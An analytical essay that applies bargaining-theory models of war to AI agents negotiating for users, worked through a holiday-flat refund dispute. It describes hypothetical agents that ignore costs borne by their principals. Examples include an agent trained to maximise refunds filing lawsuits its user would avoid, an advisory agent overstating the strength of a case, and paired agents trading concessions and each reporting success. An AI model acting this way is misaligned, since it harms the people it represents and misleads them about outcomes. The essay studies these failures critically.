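# Why AI delegates may fight when others bear the costs

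## The puzzle of costly fighting and the assumption that deciders pay

An AI agent is a software system that carries out tasks, including negotiations, for a person or an organisation with little supervision. Economists and political scientists have studied for decades why bargaining sometimes ends in lawsuits and wars, even though fighting uses up money, time or lives that the two sides could have kept. Their standard explanations assume that whoever decides to fight also bears the losses. This assumption fails when an AI agent decides whether to fight, because the losses fall on the person or organisation it represents.

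Suppose a traveller has paid $1,000 for a week in a holiday flat that turned out to have no hot water, and tells an AI agent to get the money back. The owner offers $620. The agent refuses, ends the talks and files a small-claims case. The traveller now pays the court fee, misses a day's work for the hearing and waits months for the outcome, while the agent bears none of these costs. The traveller may also find it hard to make anyone else cover them. *Can You Get Your Money Back If an AI Agent Makes a Financial Mistake?* (Bramwell, 2026) describes the legal protections for users in this position as murky.

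Whether the refusal was a bad decision depends on what going to court was worth to the traveller, which can be worked out with a simple model.

### Why rational sides should settle

The model comes from the study of war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) started from the fact that both sides lose something in a war. Whatever a war settles, both sides would have done better to agree on the same result beforehand and keep the soldiers and the money, and both know this before the fighting starts. A government may well go to war because it expects to gain more than it will lose, but this explains little, since the two governments could still have shared out what the war was going to destroy. To explain a war, we have to show what stopped them from making that deal.

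Most of the time, nothing stops rivals from settling their disputes without war. In the Modern War Institute's *The Five Reasons Wars Happen*, Christopher Blattman, a professor at the University of Chicago, points out that the leaders whom historians blame for the First World War had the same foibles when they came through earlier crises, including those over Sudan and Bosnia, without a continental war.

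In the formal version, two sides divide a prize of size 1. If they fight, the first side wins the whole prize with probability p and the second wins it with probability 1 - p. Fighting costs the first side c1 and the second side c2, so on average the first side gets p - c1 from a fight and the second gets 1 - p - c2. If they settle instead, the first side gets x and the second gets 1 - x. The first side does better than fighting if x is above p - c1. The second does better if 1 - x is above 1 - p - c2, or equivalently if x is below p + c2. Both deciders therefore prefer any settlement with x between p - c1 and p + c2 to a fight, and this set of settlements is called the bargaining range.

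With p = 0.6 and costs of 0.1 each, the range runs from 0.5 to 0.7. Its width, 0.2, is the sum of the two costs, so higher costs widen the range of settlements that both sides prefer to fighting.

The same numbers fit the holiday flat. Say the traveller has a 60% chance of winning the full $1,000 in court, and the case would cost each side $100 in fees and lost time. Going to court is then worth $500 to the traveller, and the owner can expect to lose $700. If they settle for $620, the traveller is $120 better off than in court and the owner is $80 better off. The argument is not specific to states, and Fearon notes that part of it parallels work in law and economics on bargaining before trial.

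Costs in the model are relative to the amount at stake. A $100 cost is a tenth of this refund but half of a $200 one. In a $200 dispute with the same odds, the traveller should take any offer above $20, and the owner should be willing to return the full amount. Almost any settlement is better than court in small disputes, which are the kind people will be happy to leave to software.

The result rests on three assumptions. First, there has to be a single true p that both sides could in principle agree on. In Fearon's example, two players share $100 and can fight over it for $20 each. If the odds are even, a fight is worth $30 to each of them, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30. If both feel certain of winning, each expects $80 from a fight, and no division of $100 can give both that much. Second, the sides must not like gambling. Fearon compares a leader who does to a compulsive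 gambler and doubts that there have been many, although a leader who will lose office without a victory has a reason to gamble even without liking it. Third, the prize has to be divisible.

Fearon accepts two explanations for war between rational states. The sides may have private information about their strength or willingness to fight, and a motive to misrepresent it to get a better deal. Or they may be unable to commit to a settlement that both would like, because one would later have an incentive to break it. He doubts that indivisible stakes explain much, because states can usually divide them through side payments, links to other issues or a lottery. Where leaders cannot use these devices, the obstacle is often domestic politics.

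### The case that Fearon sets aside

At the start of the article, Fearon lists three ways to explain costly wars. Leaders may be irrational, they may enjoy the benefits of war while soldiers and citizens suffer the costs, or they may take all the costs into account and end up fighting anyway. He writes only about the third. In a footnote he grants that leaders who leave the costs to the population can be acting quite rationally and calls such mechanisms "very important empirically", but says that he will not explore them. He adds that "rational unitary-actor explanations" would be a more accurate label for his subject, though a cumbersome one. A unitary-actor model treats a state as one person who decides on the war, receives the benefits and bears the costs.

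He has a fair reason for the restriction. Nobody can tell how much domestic politics contributes to war without first knowing what rational, unitary states would do. He thinks that knowing this may even lead us to see some of the causes he left out as more important.

But the restriction matters a good deal once somebody else does the bargaining. The model subtracts c1 from the payoff of whoever makes the choice. Fearon proved that a bargaining range exists for two deciders who each bear a cost of fighting, which leaves open what happens when they decide for other people. The traveller and the owner would both gain from any refund between $500 and $700, whatever software they use. Whether the agent also prefers such a refund to a court case depends on what it counts when it chooses, and the model does not guarantee that it counts the traveller's court fee.

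Jackson and Morelli's survey of the theory of war, *The Reasons for Wars* (2009), restores the missing case of agency problems, in which leaders' incentives differ from those of the populations they represent. Its other four reasons for bargaining failure are Fearon's three (private information, commitment problems and indivisible stakes) and disputes among three or more parties in which some coalition can block every agreement. Jackson and Morelli argue that agency problems can cause war even if the decision-makers are fully informed, hold consistent beliefs and could sign an enforceable agreement. It is enough that the leader runs smaller risks than the citizens or expects more gain or glory from the war. This mismatch can be expressed as a bias ratio, the decider's share of the gains divided by its share of what is at risk. Blattman, in his Modern War Institute article, puts unaccountable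 leaders first among his five reasons for war because they can ignore costs that ordinary people bear.

To allow for this, Jackson and Morelli use a broader definition of "rational". A rational decider picks the action with the highest expected payoff given its beliefs, and that payoff need not match what is good for the country. They recognise that if any payoff will do, one can call any act rational by supposing that the actor liked it, so the payoffs need some natural specification. The natural candidates for a president are office, wealth and reputation. They are less obvious for an AI agent, and the most reasonable place to look is in what its training rewarded and what it has been instructed to achieve. For example, an agent that learned to maximise the refunds it wins, with no deduction for court fees, has a different payoff from the traveller's.

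Agency problems seem to be a separate cause of war, because two enemies could exchange all their secrets and find a perfect enforcer for their treaties without changing what a leader stands to lose from a war. One could object that this is only a commitment problem in another place, since it would go away if the citizens could write a contract that made the leader feel the costs of war. Jackson and Morelli concede in a footnote that some sort of contracting failure lies behind the mismatch, but that failure is between the leader and the leader's own side.

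This matters more for AI systems than for governments. Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* applies Fearon's scheme to artificial general intelligences (AGIs), which are AI systems with broad human-level ability or better, and gives some reasons for optimism. Such systems might let a counterpart inspect copies of them, which would prove what they know and what they have committed to, or they might jointly build a successor whose goal is to carry out a treaty. Clifton doubts that these methods will be ready early on, and expects that some facts may be too complex to verify at all. Even if the methods worked and both of the causes that Fearon kept shrank, the traveller would be no better off, because the agent could show the owner's side all of its reasoning and that reasoning would still leave out the court fee.

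Clifton allows for conflicts that are costly for humans but not for the AI systems that fight them. The essay's two examples are an agent that acts to minimise another's utility and an agent that would rather punish a counterpart forever than accept less than its preferred settlement. Clifton thinks such extremes are unlikely, which seems right, but an agent that ignores costs that fall on others is much more ordinary.

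### Principals, delegates and kinds of conflict

A principal is a person or organisation that somebody else acts for. A delegate decides for a principal whether to settle or fight, and can be a head of government, a lawyer or an AI agent. In the refund case, the traveller is the principal and the agent is the delegate.

Agency slack is the room a delegate has to act in ways its principal would not want. Much of it comes from the conditions that economists give for moral hazard, which is hidden action after a contract is made. TheoryHub's *Agency Theory* lists three of them: the delegate knows more about its own actions than the principal does, it values outcomes differently, and no contract can cover all the behaviour that matters. All three apply to the traveller. Few people will read the agent's whole exchange with the owner. The agent may pursue the largest refund, while the traveller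 cares about the refund minus the trouble. And the instruction "get the money back" does not specify when the agent should stop.

A conflict is any costly failure to settle, such as a war, a lawsuit, a broken-off negotiation or an act of retaliation. The survey *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) defines conflict more broadly, as any outcome between parties with partly opposed interests that could be better for someone without being worse for anyone else. That definition includes overfishing a lake. The narrower one is more useful for bargaining, where someone turned down a deal they could have accepted.

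Conflicts have different causes, and two of them are easy to confuse with a delegate's disregard for other people's costs.

Miscoordination is conflict that arises because parties who would rather settle fail to find or carry out a settlement. It includes conflict caused by Fearon's private information and commitment problems. It can also result from mismatched conventions, as Hammond and colleagues show in a small experiment. They trained one language model on the American rule for making way for an emergency vehicle (pull over to the right) and another on the Indian rule (pull over to the left), then put the two on the same road. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, though no one gained from blocking the vehicle. Models without the special training failed in 2 of 40. Hammond and colleagues use the word "miscoordination" only for parties with identical goals, but people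 with opposed interests miscoordinate too, for instance when each side commits to a minimum demand before learning that the other has done the same.

Malice is valuing the other side's loss for its own sake. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* defines spite in much the same way and distinguishes it from punishment that serves a purpose. For example, an agent that sues one dishonest landlord so that the next will behave better is not malicious.

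Malice makes fighting more attractive, because the agent counts the other side's losses as a gain. In the refund case, an agent might count every dollar the traveller gains or spends and also value each dollar the owner loses at 50 cents. Going to court is then worth 500 + 0.5 × 700 = 850 to the agent, and a refund of R is worth 1.5 × R, so it will accept anything above about $567. It would still take the $620 offer. It would refuse only if it valued each dollar of the owner's loss at more than $1.50, and so cared more about hurting the owner than about helping the traveller. However strong its malice, it would accept an offer just short of $700. Malice on one side therefore narrows the bargaining range but never eliminates it, as long as the agent counts the traveller's costs in full.

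The agent may have refused the $620 for one of three reasons. It may have misjudged the offer, perhaps because it thought the owner was bluffing and expected another $50 by the evening. It may have badly wanted the owner to suffer. Or it may have understood the odds, the costs and the offer, borne the owner no ill will, and filed the claim because the fee and the lost day fell on somebody else. Neither of the standard remedies would work in the third case. Better communication would not help because the agent already knows everything relevant, and there is no hostility to train away.

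The question is whether a competent delegate with no hostility toward the other side can choose a fight that its principal would have avoided. The answer is not obvious, because such a delegate might be expected to take the deal, as a good lawyer would. Competent here means that the delegate estimates p and the costs about as well as anyone could and knows how to close a deal. The definition has to be this strict because otherwise every clumsy negotiator would be an example.

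## What changes when the delegate counts only part of the cost

In the bargaining model, when delegates ignore their principals' losses, fewer settlements are acceptable to both of them. But this alone doesn't rule out every settlement, so it doesn't make them fight at every opportunity.

Suppose the first delegate counts only a fraction s1 of its side's cost of fighting, and the second counts only a fraction s2. A delegate with s = 1 weighs the cost as its principal would, and one with s = 0 ignores it. The cost a delegate counts, s × c, is called the internalised cost. The first delegate values a fight at p - s1c1 and accepts any share above that. The second accepts any settlement that gives the first side less than p + s2c2. The bargaining range therefore runs from p - s1c1 to p + s2c2, and its width is s1c1 + s2c2.

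In the refund case, p = 0.6 and each side's cost is 0.1. If both delegates count only a tenth of that cost, the range runs from 0.59 to 0.61. The traveller and the owner would both gain from any refund between $500 and $700, but their agents would agree only on a refund between $590 and $610. The example is invented, and the tenth is not an estimate for any real agent.

The range is much narrower, but it still exists as long as either delegate counts any of the cost. If both count none of it, the range shrinks to the single point p, where both are indifferent between settling and fighting. A delegate that ignores the cost of a fight still has no reason to prefer fighting, because it values a 60% chance of $1,000 the same as a $600 refund.

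Ignoring the court fee cannot by itself explain why the traveller's agent refused the owner's offer of $620. Even an agent that counted none of the costs would value the court case at only $600.

### Why a narrow range is fragile

A narrow settlement range leaves less room for disagreement about the odds. The delegates can settle only if the first delegate's estimate of the first side's chance of winning exceeds the second's by less than s1c1 + s2c2. If they count the full costs, the gap can be almost 20 percentage points. If they count only a tenth of the costs, a gap of 2 points is enough to prevent a settlement. Suppose the traveller's agent puts the chance of winning at 62% and the owner's agent puts it at 59%, a difference two good lawyers could easily have over a small-claims case. The first agent then wants at least $610 and the second will pay at most $600, so they can't settle.

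The range of settlements both agents would accept may also be so narrow that no available offer falls within it. If the owner's agent may refund only whole nights, at about $143 each, four nights come to $571 and five to $714. The traveller and the owner would both prefer the four-night refund to court, but neither amount is within the agents' range of $590 to $610, so the agents would fight. This is a problem of indivisible stakes, which Fearon thinks states can usually solve by paying the difference in cash. The owner could also solve it by letting the agent refund part of a night.

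A delegate can also give the cost too much weight. Jackson and Morelli point out in *Political Bias and War* that a democratic leader who would lose office after a defeat may do this with the losses from war. An agent with s = 2, perhaps because its developer penalised it heavily for every dispute that reached a court, would accept a refund of $450 even when going to court is worth $500 to the traveller.

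### When no settlement is left

If the first delegate gets a private benefit of 0.03 from fighting, whether it wins or loses, the least it will accept rises from 0.59 to 0.62. The second delegate will concede at most 0.61, so there is no settlement that both prefer to a fight. They fight even though they agree on the odds, know each other's costs and could sign a binding contract.

Game Theory 101's *Bargaining and Leaders* treats a leader's personal benefit from war as a reduction in the cost of war. Here the first delegate counts a cost of 0.01 and gets a benefit of 0.03, so its net cost is -0.02 and it would give up a little of what is in dispute for the chance to fight. The bargaining range disappears when the benefit is larger than the sum of the two internalised costs. If both delegates counted their costs in full, the benefit would have to exceed 0.2, a fifth of everything in dispute.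 When they count a tenth, it only has to exceed 0.02. The main danger of ignoring costs, at least between well-informed delegates, is that a trivial benefit can then be enough to cause a fight.

Such benefits are easy to find for political leaders. Jackson and Morelli mention power, personal recognition, easier re-election in wartime, and gains for friends or for companies with ties to the leader. Military rulers may also value a war because it keeps their troops occupied. For an AI agent, the benefit could come from a habit left over from training. If a developer rewarded the agent for completing legal filings, it might treat a filed claim as worth an extra $30, in which case it would turn down $619.

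The owner could still settle with this agent if she did her own bargaining. She would pay up to $700 to stay out of court, and the agent would accept anything above $620. The settlement range is empty only because her side has also handed the decision to an agent that counts a tenth of her costs. So a benefit that is harmless against a human counterpart can cause a fight when both sides use software.

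Somebody could also pay the delegate to settle. The fight destroys 0.2, but a bonus of slightly more than 0.01 for settling would bring the first delegate's minimum back below 0.61. *War as an Internal Information Problem* (Davis, 2021, preliminary draft) summarises a general version of this argument. If the people who gain from peace can compensate the people who gain from war at no cost, a peaceful deal is always available, so a leader's bias can cause war only when such payments are costly or impossible. Davis adds that promises of compensation may not be credible, because the public has no reason to pay a leader once the danger of war has passed.

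A $10 bonus is unlikely to influence software that has no use for money. The traveller would have to change the agent's goals, and would first have to know that they were wrong.

### One demand and a hidden cost

So far both delegates have known everything relevant. Suppose now that only the owner's side knows c2, the true cost to the owner of a court case, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and m. Both agents still know p, and each knows what fraction of the costs the other counts. The traveller's agent makes one final demand, and the owner's agent either pays or goes to court.

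Write the demand as p + d, so that d is the amount asked for on top of the average result in court. The owner's agent refuses if its internalised cost, s2c2, is below d. This happens with probability d/(s2m). If the owner's agent accepts, the traveller's agent does better than in court by d + s1c1, the extra money plus the cost it would have counted. Its expected gain over going straight to court is

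(1 - d/(s2m)) × (d + s1c1).

A higher demand increases the second factor and reduces the first. The product is largest at d = (s2m - s1c1)/2. Dividing this by s2m gives the chance of a fight:

(1/2) × (1 - s1c1/(s2m)).

If s1c1 is greater than s2m, the best choice is d = 0. The other side always accepts this, so the chance of a fight is zero.

The appendix to Fearon's article gives the general version, in which a state chooses how much to demand without knowing its opponent's cost. Fearon shows that some risk of war always remains if that state's own cost is small enough. He means the state's real cost, but the same proof applies to a delegate that faces a large cost and counts very little of it.

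With c1 = 0.1 and m = 0.2, the owner's average cost is the same $100 as before. The table gives the results for four pairs of agents, again with invented numbers. The last two columns include the real costs of going to court, even when the agents count only part of them.

| Who discounts the costs | Demand | Chance of court | Traveller gets on average | Owner pays on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
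| Nobody | $650 | 25% | $613 | $644 |
| Both agents count a tenth | $605 | 25% | $579 | $610 |
| Only the traveller's agent, which counts a tenth | $695 | 47.5% | $602 | $672 |
| Only the owner's agent, which counts half | $600 | 0% | $600 | $600 |

The first row shows the ordinary problem of private information. Asking for $650 is a reasonable gamble for the traveller, but it fails whenever the owner's cost is under $50.

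In the second row the range is a tenth as wide, but the risk is the same. The traveller's agent has less to lose from a refusal, but it also has less to gain by asking for more, because it knows the owner's agent will concede at most $620. Both amounts shrink in proportion, so the agent takes the same risk. In this model, a narrow range does not make fights more common if the two delegates are equally careless.

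The risk of going to court depends on the difference between the two agents in how much of the costs they count. When only the traveller's agent discounts the costs, it can still hope for a refund of up to $800 but sees little to lose from a refusal, so it asks for $695 and nearly half of all cases end in court. The risk cannot rise above 50%, even if the agent counts no cost at all, because a refused demand earns it nothing extra.

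The traveller may not notice the difference, because the more aggressive agent costs them only about $10 on average compared with the first row, since it wins larger refunds when the owner gives in. The owner loses about $29. Together they waste $70 on court cases instead of $31, and the owner, who did not choose the agent, bears most of the increase.

In the last row, a tougher responder surprisingly leads to peace. If the owner's agent counts only half of the costs, it will never pay more than $700. The traveller's agent still counts its own $100 cost in full, and the chance of getting slightly more is no longer worth the risk, so it asks for $600 and gets it. The owner is better off with this agent than with one that counts all the costs, which is one reason to appoint a tough delegate.

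But this toughness prevents every fight only if the traveller's agent knows about it. If the traveller's agent wrongly assumes that the owner's agent counts all the costs, it asks for $650. The owner's agent then refuses whenever the true cost is under $100, which doubles the chance of court to 50%. That should worry anyone who deploys agents whose priorities outsiders cannot see.

The owner's agent could announce that a court case would cost the owner next to nothing, but Fearon explains that this would not help. If the announcement lowered the demand, every owner would make it, whether or not it was true, so the traveller's agent should ignore it. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. German leaders gave the warning little weight because they knew Russia had a reason to sound firm even if it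 was bluffing.

Proof works better than talk. Jackson and Morelli explain in their survey that the strongest type of country wants to reveal its strength if it can do so peacefully and credibly, then the next strongest wants to do the same, and so on until only the weakest stays silent. Similarly, an owner who can prove that her sister is a lawyer will do so. Once the traveller's agent knows the owner's cost, it can ask for the most that the owner's agent will pay, and the case never reaches court. This works for any positive s2, however small. But proof would not have helped the two delegates with no settlement left, because they had nothing more to learn.

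The exact percentages depend on the assumption that the traveller's agent makes only one offer. Leventoglu and Tarar (2008) note that Fearon's model allows only one take-it-or-leave-it proposal, while the political scientist Robert Powell allowed a potentially endless series of offers and counteroffers and still found that uncertainty can lead to war. With a second round, the traveller's agent could learn from a refusal that the owner's costs are probably low, and ask for less. Some of the cases that go to court in the table would then settle in the second round. The owner's agent might also refuse the first demand to get a better second one. Delay would also have costs, such as the traveller's wait for the money, and an agent could ignore those too.

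The one-offer model also gives all the bargaining power to the side that makes the demand and assumes the delegate has the final word. Davis models a delegate that only advises: an intelligence agency that is keener on war than its leader and knows whether the country's strength is high, medium or nil. The agency reports nil strength truthfully, because it does not want a hopeless war, but it reports medium strength as high. The leader may then demand too much and end up in a war that an honest report would have prevented. An agent that overstates the strength of the traveller's case could do the same damage, even if the traveller makes every decision.

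### Legislators with sons of draft age

All of this assumes that deciders give less weight to costs that fall on other people. That is hard to test on real wars, because leaders who face different personal costs usually differ in many other ways. *No Kin in the Game* (McGuirk, Hilger and Miller, 2023) provides the best test. It compares votes on conscription in the US Congress between legislators who had sons of draft age and legislators who had daughters of the same age. A child's sex is close to random, so the two groups should otherwise vote alike.

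Having a draft-age son made legislators 7 to 11 percentage points less likely to vote for conscription. Their support recovered when the son became too old for the draft.

In the April 2023 revision of their working paper, McGuirk, Hilger and Miller (2017) identify 248 roll calls on conscription from 1917 to 1974, a period that covers both world wars, Korea and Vietnam. They could classify 140 of these as clearly for or against the draft, often using newspaper reports from the week of the debate. The main comparison uses 103 roll calls and 1,427 legislators, who cast 9,920 votes and supported conscription 58% of the time. It holds constant each legislator's number of sons and number of daughters, so the result is not a general effect of raising boys. On votes unrelated to the draft, the two groups behaved the same.

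The recovery helps rule out another explanation. A legislator with a son at risk might study the war more closely, learn how bad it is and oppose the draft out of concern for everyone's sons. That concern should last after the legislator's own son is safe, but support for conscription was about 12.5 points higher one year after the son passed the age limit than one year before. McGuirk told Tufts Now, his university's news site, that a legislator's ideology was unlikely to have changed over such a short period, whereas the personal cost of the war certainly had.

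In the model's terms, the study is evidence that s is below 1 for costs that fall on strangers, relative to costs that fall on the decider's own family. The United States drafted about 2.8 million men in the First World War. One more man at risk would make no noticeable difference to a legislator who gave each of them equal weight. McGuirk and colleagues estimate that a man on the draft register had only a 0.2% chance of dying in battle, although a son could suffer in many other ways, and avoiding service had its own drawbacks.

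McGuirk and colleagues acknowledge that their study does not establish which group voted as the public would have wanted. Legislators with daughters may have given too little weight to the cost, or those with sons may have given it too much and neglected the benefits of a larger army. They also find that during the First World War, when the draft seems to have been popular, legislators with draft-age sons were less likely to win re-election. So the votes of legislators with sons can't be treated as an unbiased standard for judging the others.

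Voting for conscription is also different from choosing a war. Most of these votes concerned wars already under way, so they affected how many soldiers fought and for how long. The legislators were not bargaining with the enemy, and a vote for the draft did not normally mean rejecting a settlement. In principle, a larger army could even have improved the peace terms.

McGuirk and colleagues estimate that 30 of the 88 roll calls that went in favour of conscription would have gone the other way if every member of Congress had had a draft-age son. Some of the votes came closer to a choice between war and peace, including one of these 30, a failed attempt in the Senate in 1971 to withdraw from Southeast Asia altogether, two years before the Paris Peace Accords. The estimate assumes that nothing else would have changed, including which proposals came to a vote, so it is only a rough guide to how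 much the legislators' distance from the costs mattered.

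## When a delegate counts gains more heavily than losses

In the cost-share model, delegates valued the prize exactly as their principals did but gave the wrong weight to the cost of fighting. Political leaders often also have a larger share in their country's gains from war than in its losses. A king who conquers a province, for example, can keep the best estates for himself, while his subjects would bear most of the losses from a defeat. Jackson and Morelli built their model of war around this imbalance.

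### When a leader wants war

In the model, a war costs each country a fraction C of its own wealth, whether it wins or loses. The winner also takes a fraction G of the loser's wealth. The leader controls a share a of the country's wealth and would receive a share a′ of anything the country won. The bias ratio, B, is a′ divided by a.

The leader compares two amounts. The expected gain is a′ × (chance of winning) × G × (rival's wealth). The expected loss is a × [C + (chance of losing) × G] × (own wealth), since the country pays C for certain and gives up G only if it loses. Dividing both by a gives the condition for wanting war:

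B × (chance of winning) × G × (rival's wealth) > [C + (chance of losing) × G] × (own wealth).

In one of Jackson and Morelli's examples, two countries each have a wealth of 100 and an even chance of winning a war. The winner takes 40 from the loser (G = 0.4), and each country loses 10 whether it wins or not (C = 0.1). Each country's expected gain is 20, and its expected loss is 30, which is the certain 10 plus half of 40. War therefore costs each country 10 on average.

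A leader with 1% of both the gains and the losses expects to win 0.2 and lose 0.3, so stays at peace, as someone who owned the whole country would. A leader with 2% of the gains and 1% of the losses expects to win 0.4 and lose 0.3, so wants war. In this example, a leader wants war when B, the share of the gains divided by the share of the losses, is above 1.5. The size of the shares makes no difference, so a delegate can decide well with very little at stake, as long as its shares of the gains and losses are equal.

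This is exactly true only because every amount in the model is proportional to wealth. Jackson and Morelli expect that adding fixed costs and benefits would change little, but it could change a lot for delegates with tiny stakes. The leader with 1% of everything loses only 0.1 by going to war, so a medal worth 0.11 would be enough to tempt them, while a leader who owned the whole country would need a medal worth more than 10.

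A leader can also want war without being biased. Suppose one country has a wealth of 60, the other has 100, and the odds are still even. The poorer country expects to gain 20 and lose 18, so its citizens would want this war too. Jackson and Morelli prove that at most one of two unbiased countries can be in this position, so the other has a reason to pay for peace.

### What the other side will pay

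In the example with equal countries, an unbiased leader expects to lose 10 from a war and will pay up to 10 to avoid it. Jackson and Morelli assume that leaders get the same share of a peace payment as of the spoils of war. A biased leader then accepts any payment above 20 - 30/B, where 20 is the country's expected gain from war, 30 is its expected loss, and B is the bias ratio.

| Bias ratio of the leader who threatens war | Least this leader accepts | Most an unbiased rival pays | Result |
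|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0 | 10 | Peace without a payment |
| 2 | 5 | 10 | Peace for a payment |
| 3 | 10 | 10 | Peace, but only at exactly 10 |
| 4 | 12.5 | 10 | War |

If both leaders have ratios above 1.5, they fight no matter what either offers. Each already prefers war to peace on the present terms, so neither will give up anything to keep the peace.

A milder bias on the other side can also prevent a settlement. A leader with a ratio of 1.4 would never start this war, but would pay at most 2 to prevent it (30 - 20 × 1.4). A rival with a ratio of 2 will accept no less than 5, so they fight. An unbiased leader would have paid the 5.

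Jackson and Morelli point out an odd way around this. On a strict reading of the model, two biased leaders would like their countries to pay each other, because each leader keeps a large share of what comes in and bears a small share of what goes out. If both have a ratio of 2, both would prefer a swap of slightly more than 10 in each direction to war. Jackson and Morelli admit that this may seem contrived, since much of what real leaders want from war is glory or power, which they cannot swap. Such a deal is easier to imagine between software agents. Two agents that learned to collect concessions and ignore the ones they gave could trade concessions that neither principal wanted, and both report a success.

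### Why the bargaining range can vanish

If a delegate ignores the cost of fighting, the bargaining range narrows, but it cannot disappear unless the delegate also gets some private benefit from a fight. A high bias ratio can eliminate the range because the delegate then discounts the losses from defeat as well as the cost of fighting.

Of the expected loss of 30, 10 is waste and 20 is wealth that the rival would take. A leader who ignored the waste but counted the other 20 in full would expect to gain 20 and lose 20, and would accept any payment to stay at peace. A leader who discounts the whole 30 can start to see war as profitable, and then has to be paid to give it up. That payment can only come from what peace saves, which is 10 for each country, or 20 in total. At a ratio of 3, the leader counts the loss of 30 as only 10, and the 20 left out equals the entire saving. Above 3, the rival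 would have to pay more than the war would cost it.

Negotiations in the refund case, as described so far, cannot break down in this way. The traveller risks only the $100 cost of going to court, so an agent with a bias ratio of B accepts anything above $600 - $100/B. This never exceeds $600, and the owner would pay up to $700, so a settlement is always possible. For negotiations to break down, the agent must be able to risk something else that belongs to the traveller.

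Suppose the owner also holds a $500 deposit and says the traveller broke a table. The winner in court gets both the $1,000 and the deposit. With the same 60% chance of winning, the traveller's expected gain is $600. The expected loss is $300, from the $100 cost and a 40% chance of losing the $500 deposit. So the traveller should accept the deposit back plus any refund above $300, and the owner should be willing to return the deposit and refund up to $500.

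The agent's minimum is now $600 - $300/B. If B is 2, the minimum is $450 and the case settles. If B is 4, the minimum is $525, which is more than the owner will pay, so the case goes to court. The numbers are invented, but they suggest that an agent that underweights losses is most dangerous when the principal has something to lose besides the cost of the dispute, such as a deposit, a job or a long relationship with a supplier.

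### Peace between unbiased delegates

Jackson and Morelli's main positive result, which they call unbiased peace, is that two unbiased leaders never go to war if they can pay each other and the recipient can commit to peace afterwards. An unbiased leader gives equal weight to a dollar gained and a dollar lost, so a payment only moves wealth between the two sides, while a war destroys some of it. In the example with wealth of 60 and 100, the poorer country accepts anything above 2 and the richer one pays up to 18. The gap of 16 is a tenth of their combined wealth, which is the amount the war would have destroyed.

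They offer this to explain why democracies rarely fight each other. Elected leaders may share the gains and losses of war in roughly the same proportions as their citizens, in which case two democracies can always find a deal, even if they have no values in common. On this account, democracy helps keep the peace only by making leaders less biased, so two democracies with sufficiently biased leaders could still fight.

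The commitment matters because a country could take the payment and attack anyway. A payment gives the recipient more to lose and leaves the payer with less to take, but it can also improve the recipient's chances in a war. In another of Jackson and Morelli's examples, an unbiased leader faces a leader with a ratio of 4 and is willing to pay up to 10. If a payment of 10 raises the recipient's chance of winning from 50% to 75%, the recipient attacks after receiving it. A payment of 8 keeps the peace if it barely changes the odds. Without commitment, even two unbiased countries can end up at war. The traveller and the owner face less of this risk because a court will normally enforce a signed settlement.

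In *Bargaining with a biased autocrat*, Krainin and Slinkman (2017) extend the model to a biased leader who stays in power for many periods, and find that war sometimes breaks out only after a substantial delay. A few years of peace are therefore weak evidence that a leader is unbiased.

Bias alone does not cause war, since the people who gain from peace could pay off those who gain from war. Davis's *War as a Redistributive Problem* models transfers that lose some of the money along the way. If a fifth is lost, Davis's formulas imply that a government that cares almost entirely about the group that gains from war will choose war unless peace is worth at least 25% more than war. Jackson and Morelli likewise write that if everyone involved could make payments and commit completely, the parties could reach an efficient outcome, so wars require some imperfection in the bargaining. The bias ratio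 measures how far a delegate's incentives are from its principal's, but for war to occur, something must also prevent people from correcting those incentives.

### What an AI agent can have at stake

The shares in the model are shares of property. An AI agent that owns nothing has a′ = 0 and a = 0, so their ratio is undefined and the model, taken literally, yields no prediction about that agent.

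Jackson and Morelli also let the ratio stand for anything else that distorts a leader's view of the gains, including the power that a general might win in a war. For an AI agent, a′ and a can be the weights that its choices give to the principal's gains and losses. An agent that will risk $4 of the traveller's money for an expected gain of $1 has a bias ratio of 4, even if it owns no property.

The law gives human agents a reason to count losses. According to *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025), they must put the principal's interests ahead of their own, and those who break their duties can be sued for the return of money and possibly for punitive damages. A lawyer who gambles with a client's deposit also risks their own career. A software agent has no career or savings to lose, so the threat of a lawsuit can affect it only through the people who build and use it.

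In Jackson and Morelli's model, a leader who takes a large share of the spoils then owns more of the country, and so has more to lose next time. A leader with 1% of the country's wealth and 2% of the spoils starts with a ratio of 2. After one victory in the example above, the leader owns about 1.3% of the country and the ratio falls to about 1.5. An AI agent does not gain a stake by winning refunds, so its ratio stays where training and instructions have set it.

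### Where a high ratio could come from

The simplest source of this bias is a training reward that counts wins and leaves out losses. Suppose a developer gives a refund agent one point for every dollar it gets from the other side and deducts nothing when the user loses a deposit. The weight on losses is then zero and the bias ratio is infinite, so in the deposit case the agent turns down any offer under $600. A small penalty may not be enough. If the developer subtracts a quarter of a point for each dollar the user loses or spends, the ratio is 4 and the agent still goes to court. Outsiders can seldom see the rewards used to train commercial products, so it is hard for them to know how common this is. Developers could easily make this mistake, because the agent's records show the refund but not the user's lost day of work.

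The user can create the same problem with an instruction that names a goal but not what could be lost in pursuing it. "Get the money back", for example, does not mention the deposit. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, argue that such gaps are common because anticipating every scenario would be prohibitively expensive. A sensible human would ask what else the traveller might lose, but whether a model does so depends on what it learned to assume.

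Liang and Xu (2026) provide some evidence on costs that instructions leave out. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, they ran 9,840 negotiations between language models, in which a buyer and a seller had to agree on a quantity and a payment. In most of them, the instructions explained that profits would shrink with every round of delay. When Liang and Xu removed this cost from both the instructions and the payoffs, bargaining took 4.02 rounds on average instead of 3.39. The slower agents did nothing wrong, since delay no longer reduced profits, but an agent would presumably behave the same way if delay were costly and its user had forgotten to mention it.

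Mentioning the cost only partly solved the problem. Across the main negotiations, the agents took 2.98 rounds on average, while ideally rational bargainers would have taken 1.25. The delay destroyed 21% to 34% of the profit the two sides could have made together.

A developer's commercial interest could also tilt the weights. Companies already sell agents that argue with businesses on a customer's behalf. Such a company could charge 20% of whatever its agent recovers and pay none of the customer's losses. Suppose that in the deposit case the owner offers $480 and the return of the deposit. The company would earn $96 from the settlement and, on average, $120 from going to court. After the fee, the traveller would keep $384 from the settlement and expect only $180 from court. On average, going to court would earn the company $24 more than settling and leave the traveller with $204 less.

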